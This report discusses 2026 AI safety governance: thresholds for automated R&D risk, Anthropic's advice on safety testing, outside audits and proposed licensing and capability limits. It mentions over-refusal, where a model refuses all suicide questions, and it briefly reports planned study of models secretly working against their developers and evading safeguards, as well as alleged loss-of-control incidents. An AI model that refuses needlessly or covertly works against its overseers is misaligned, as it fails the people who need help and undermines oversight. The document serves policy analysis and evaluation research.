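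In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The recent acceleration appears when the scores of unreleased models are included.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Two assessors can therefore agree about the danger while disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ideally, models cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low.

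According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic then stated on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second is partly a forecast. A developer that needs months to improve its security has good reason to act on a forecast, since a test of the finished model might come too late.

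#### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

Better tests would reduce some of this uncertainty. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises advice that Anthropic published on 13 November. Evaluators should first define exactly which behaviour they want to test, then check for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on safety while failing people who need help.

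Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations, and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and its errors are independent, about 18% of 20-answer conversations will contain at least one. A developer that accepts a failure rate of 5% would approve the model after testing single answers but reject it after testing whole conversations. Real users also adapt their questions to earlier answers, so Anthropic suggests having another AI model play the user.

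The advice also distinguishes tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether an intervention changed its behaviour. A developer choosing safeguards needs the second kind, because how likely harm must be before a safeguard is worth using depends partly on how much harm the safeguard prevents. AI judges can make either kind of test misleading. For example, a judge may approve an answer because it contains a warning, even though it still includes the harmful instructions.

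### Outside checks and proposed rules

Developers still run most of these tests themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since arranged for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

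Even when a developer gives an assessor access to its evidence, the public may not be able to check the assessor's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could show other developers how to go faster. A regulator with the authority to demand the evidence could avoid this trade-off by reading it in confidence.

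Amodei wants legislation to provide that authority. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the proposal would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test models, and regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies could not then remove the action tied to a test result.

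OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. An inconclusive test would then stop training, whereas a company that runs tests to decide whether to lift safeguards can leave them in place and carry on if the results are inconclusive. Developers would have a strong reason to design tests that can provide evidence of safety, but also a reason to accept weak evidence, so it would matter who judged it.

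OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a limit. OpenAI did not specify how this would be enforced. OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average log score, if the score uses natural logarithms, so an average log score of 1.61 gives a perplexity of e^1.61, or about 5. Lower is better for both measures.

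Perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, so it is a poor guide to particular dangers. A model could become much better at hacking while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' results, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.
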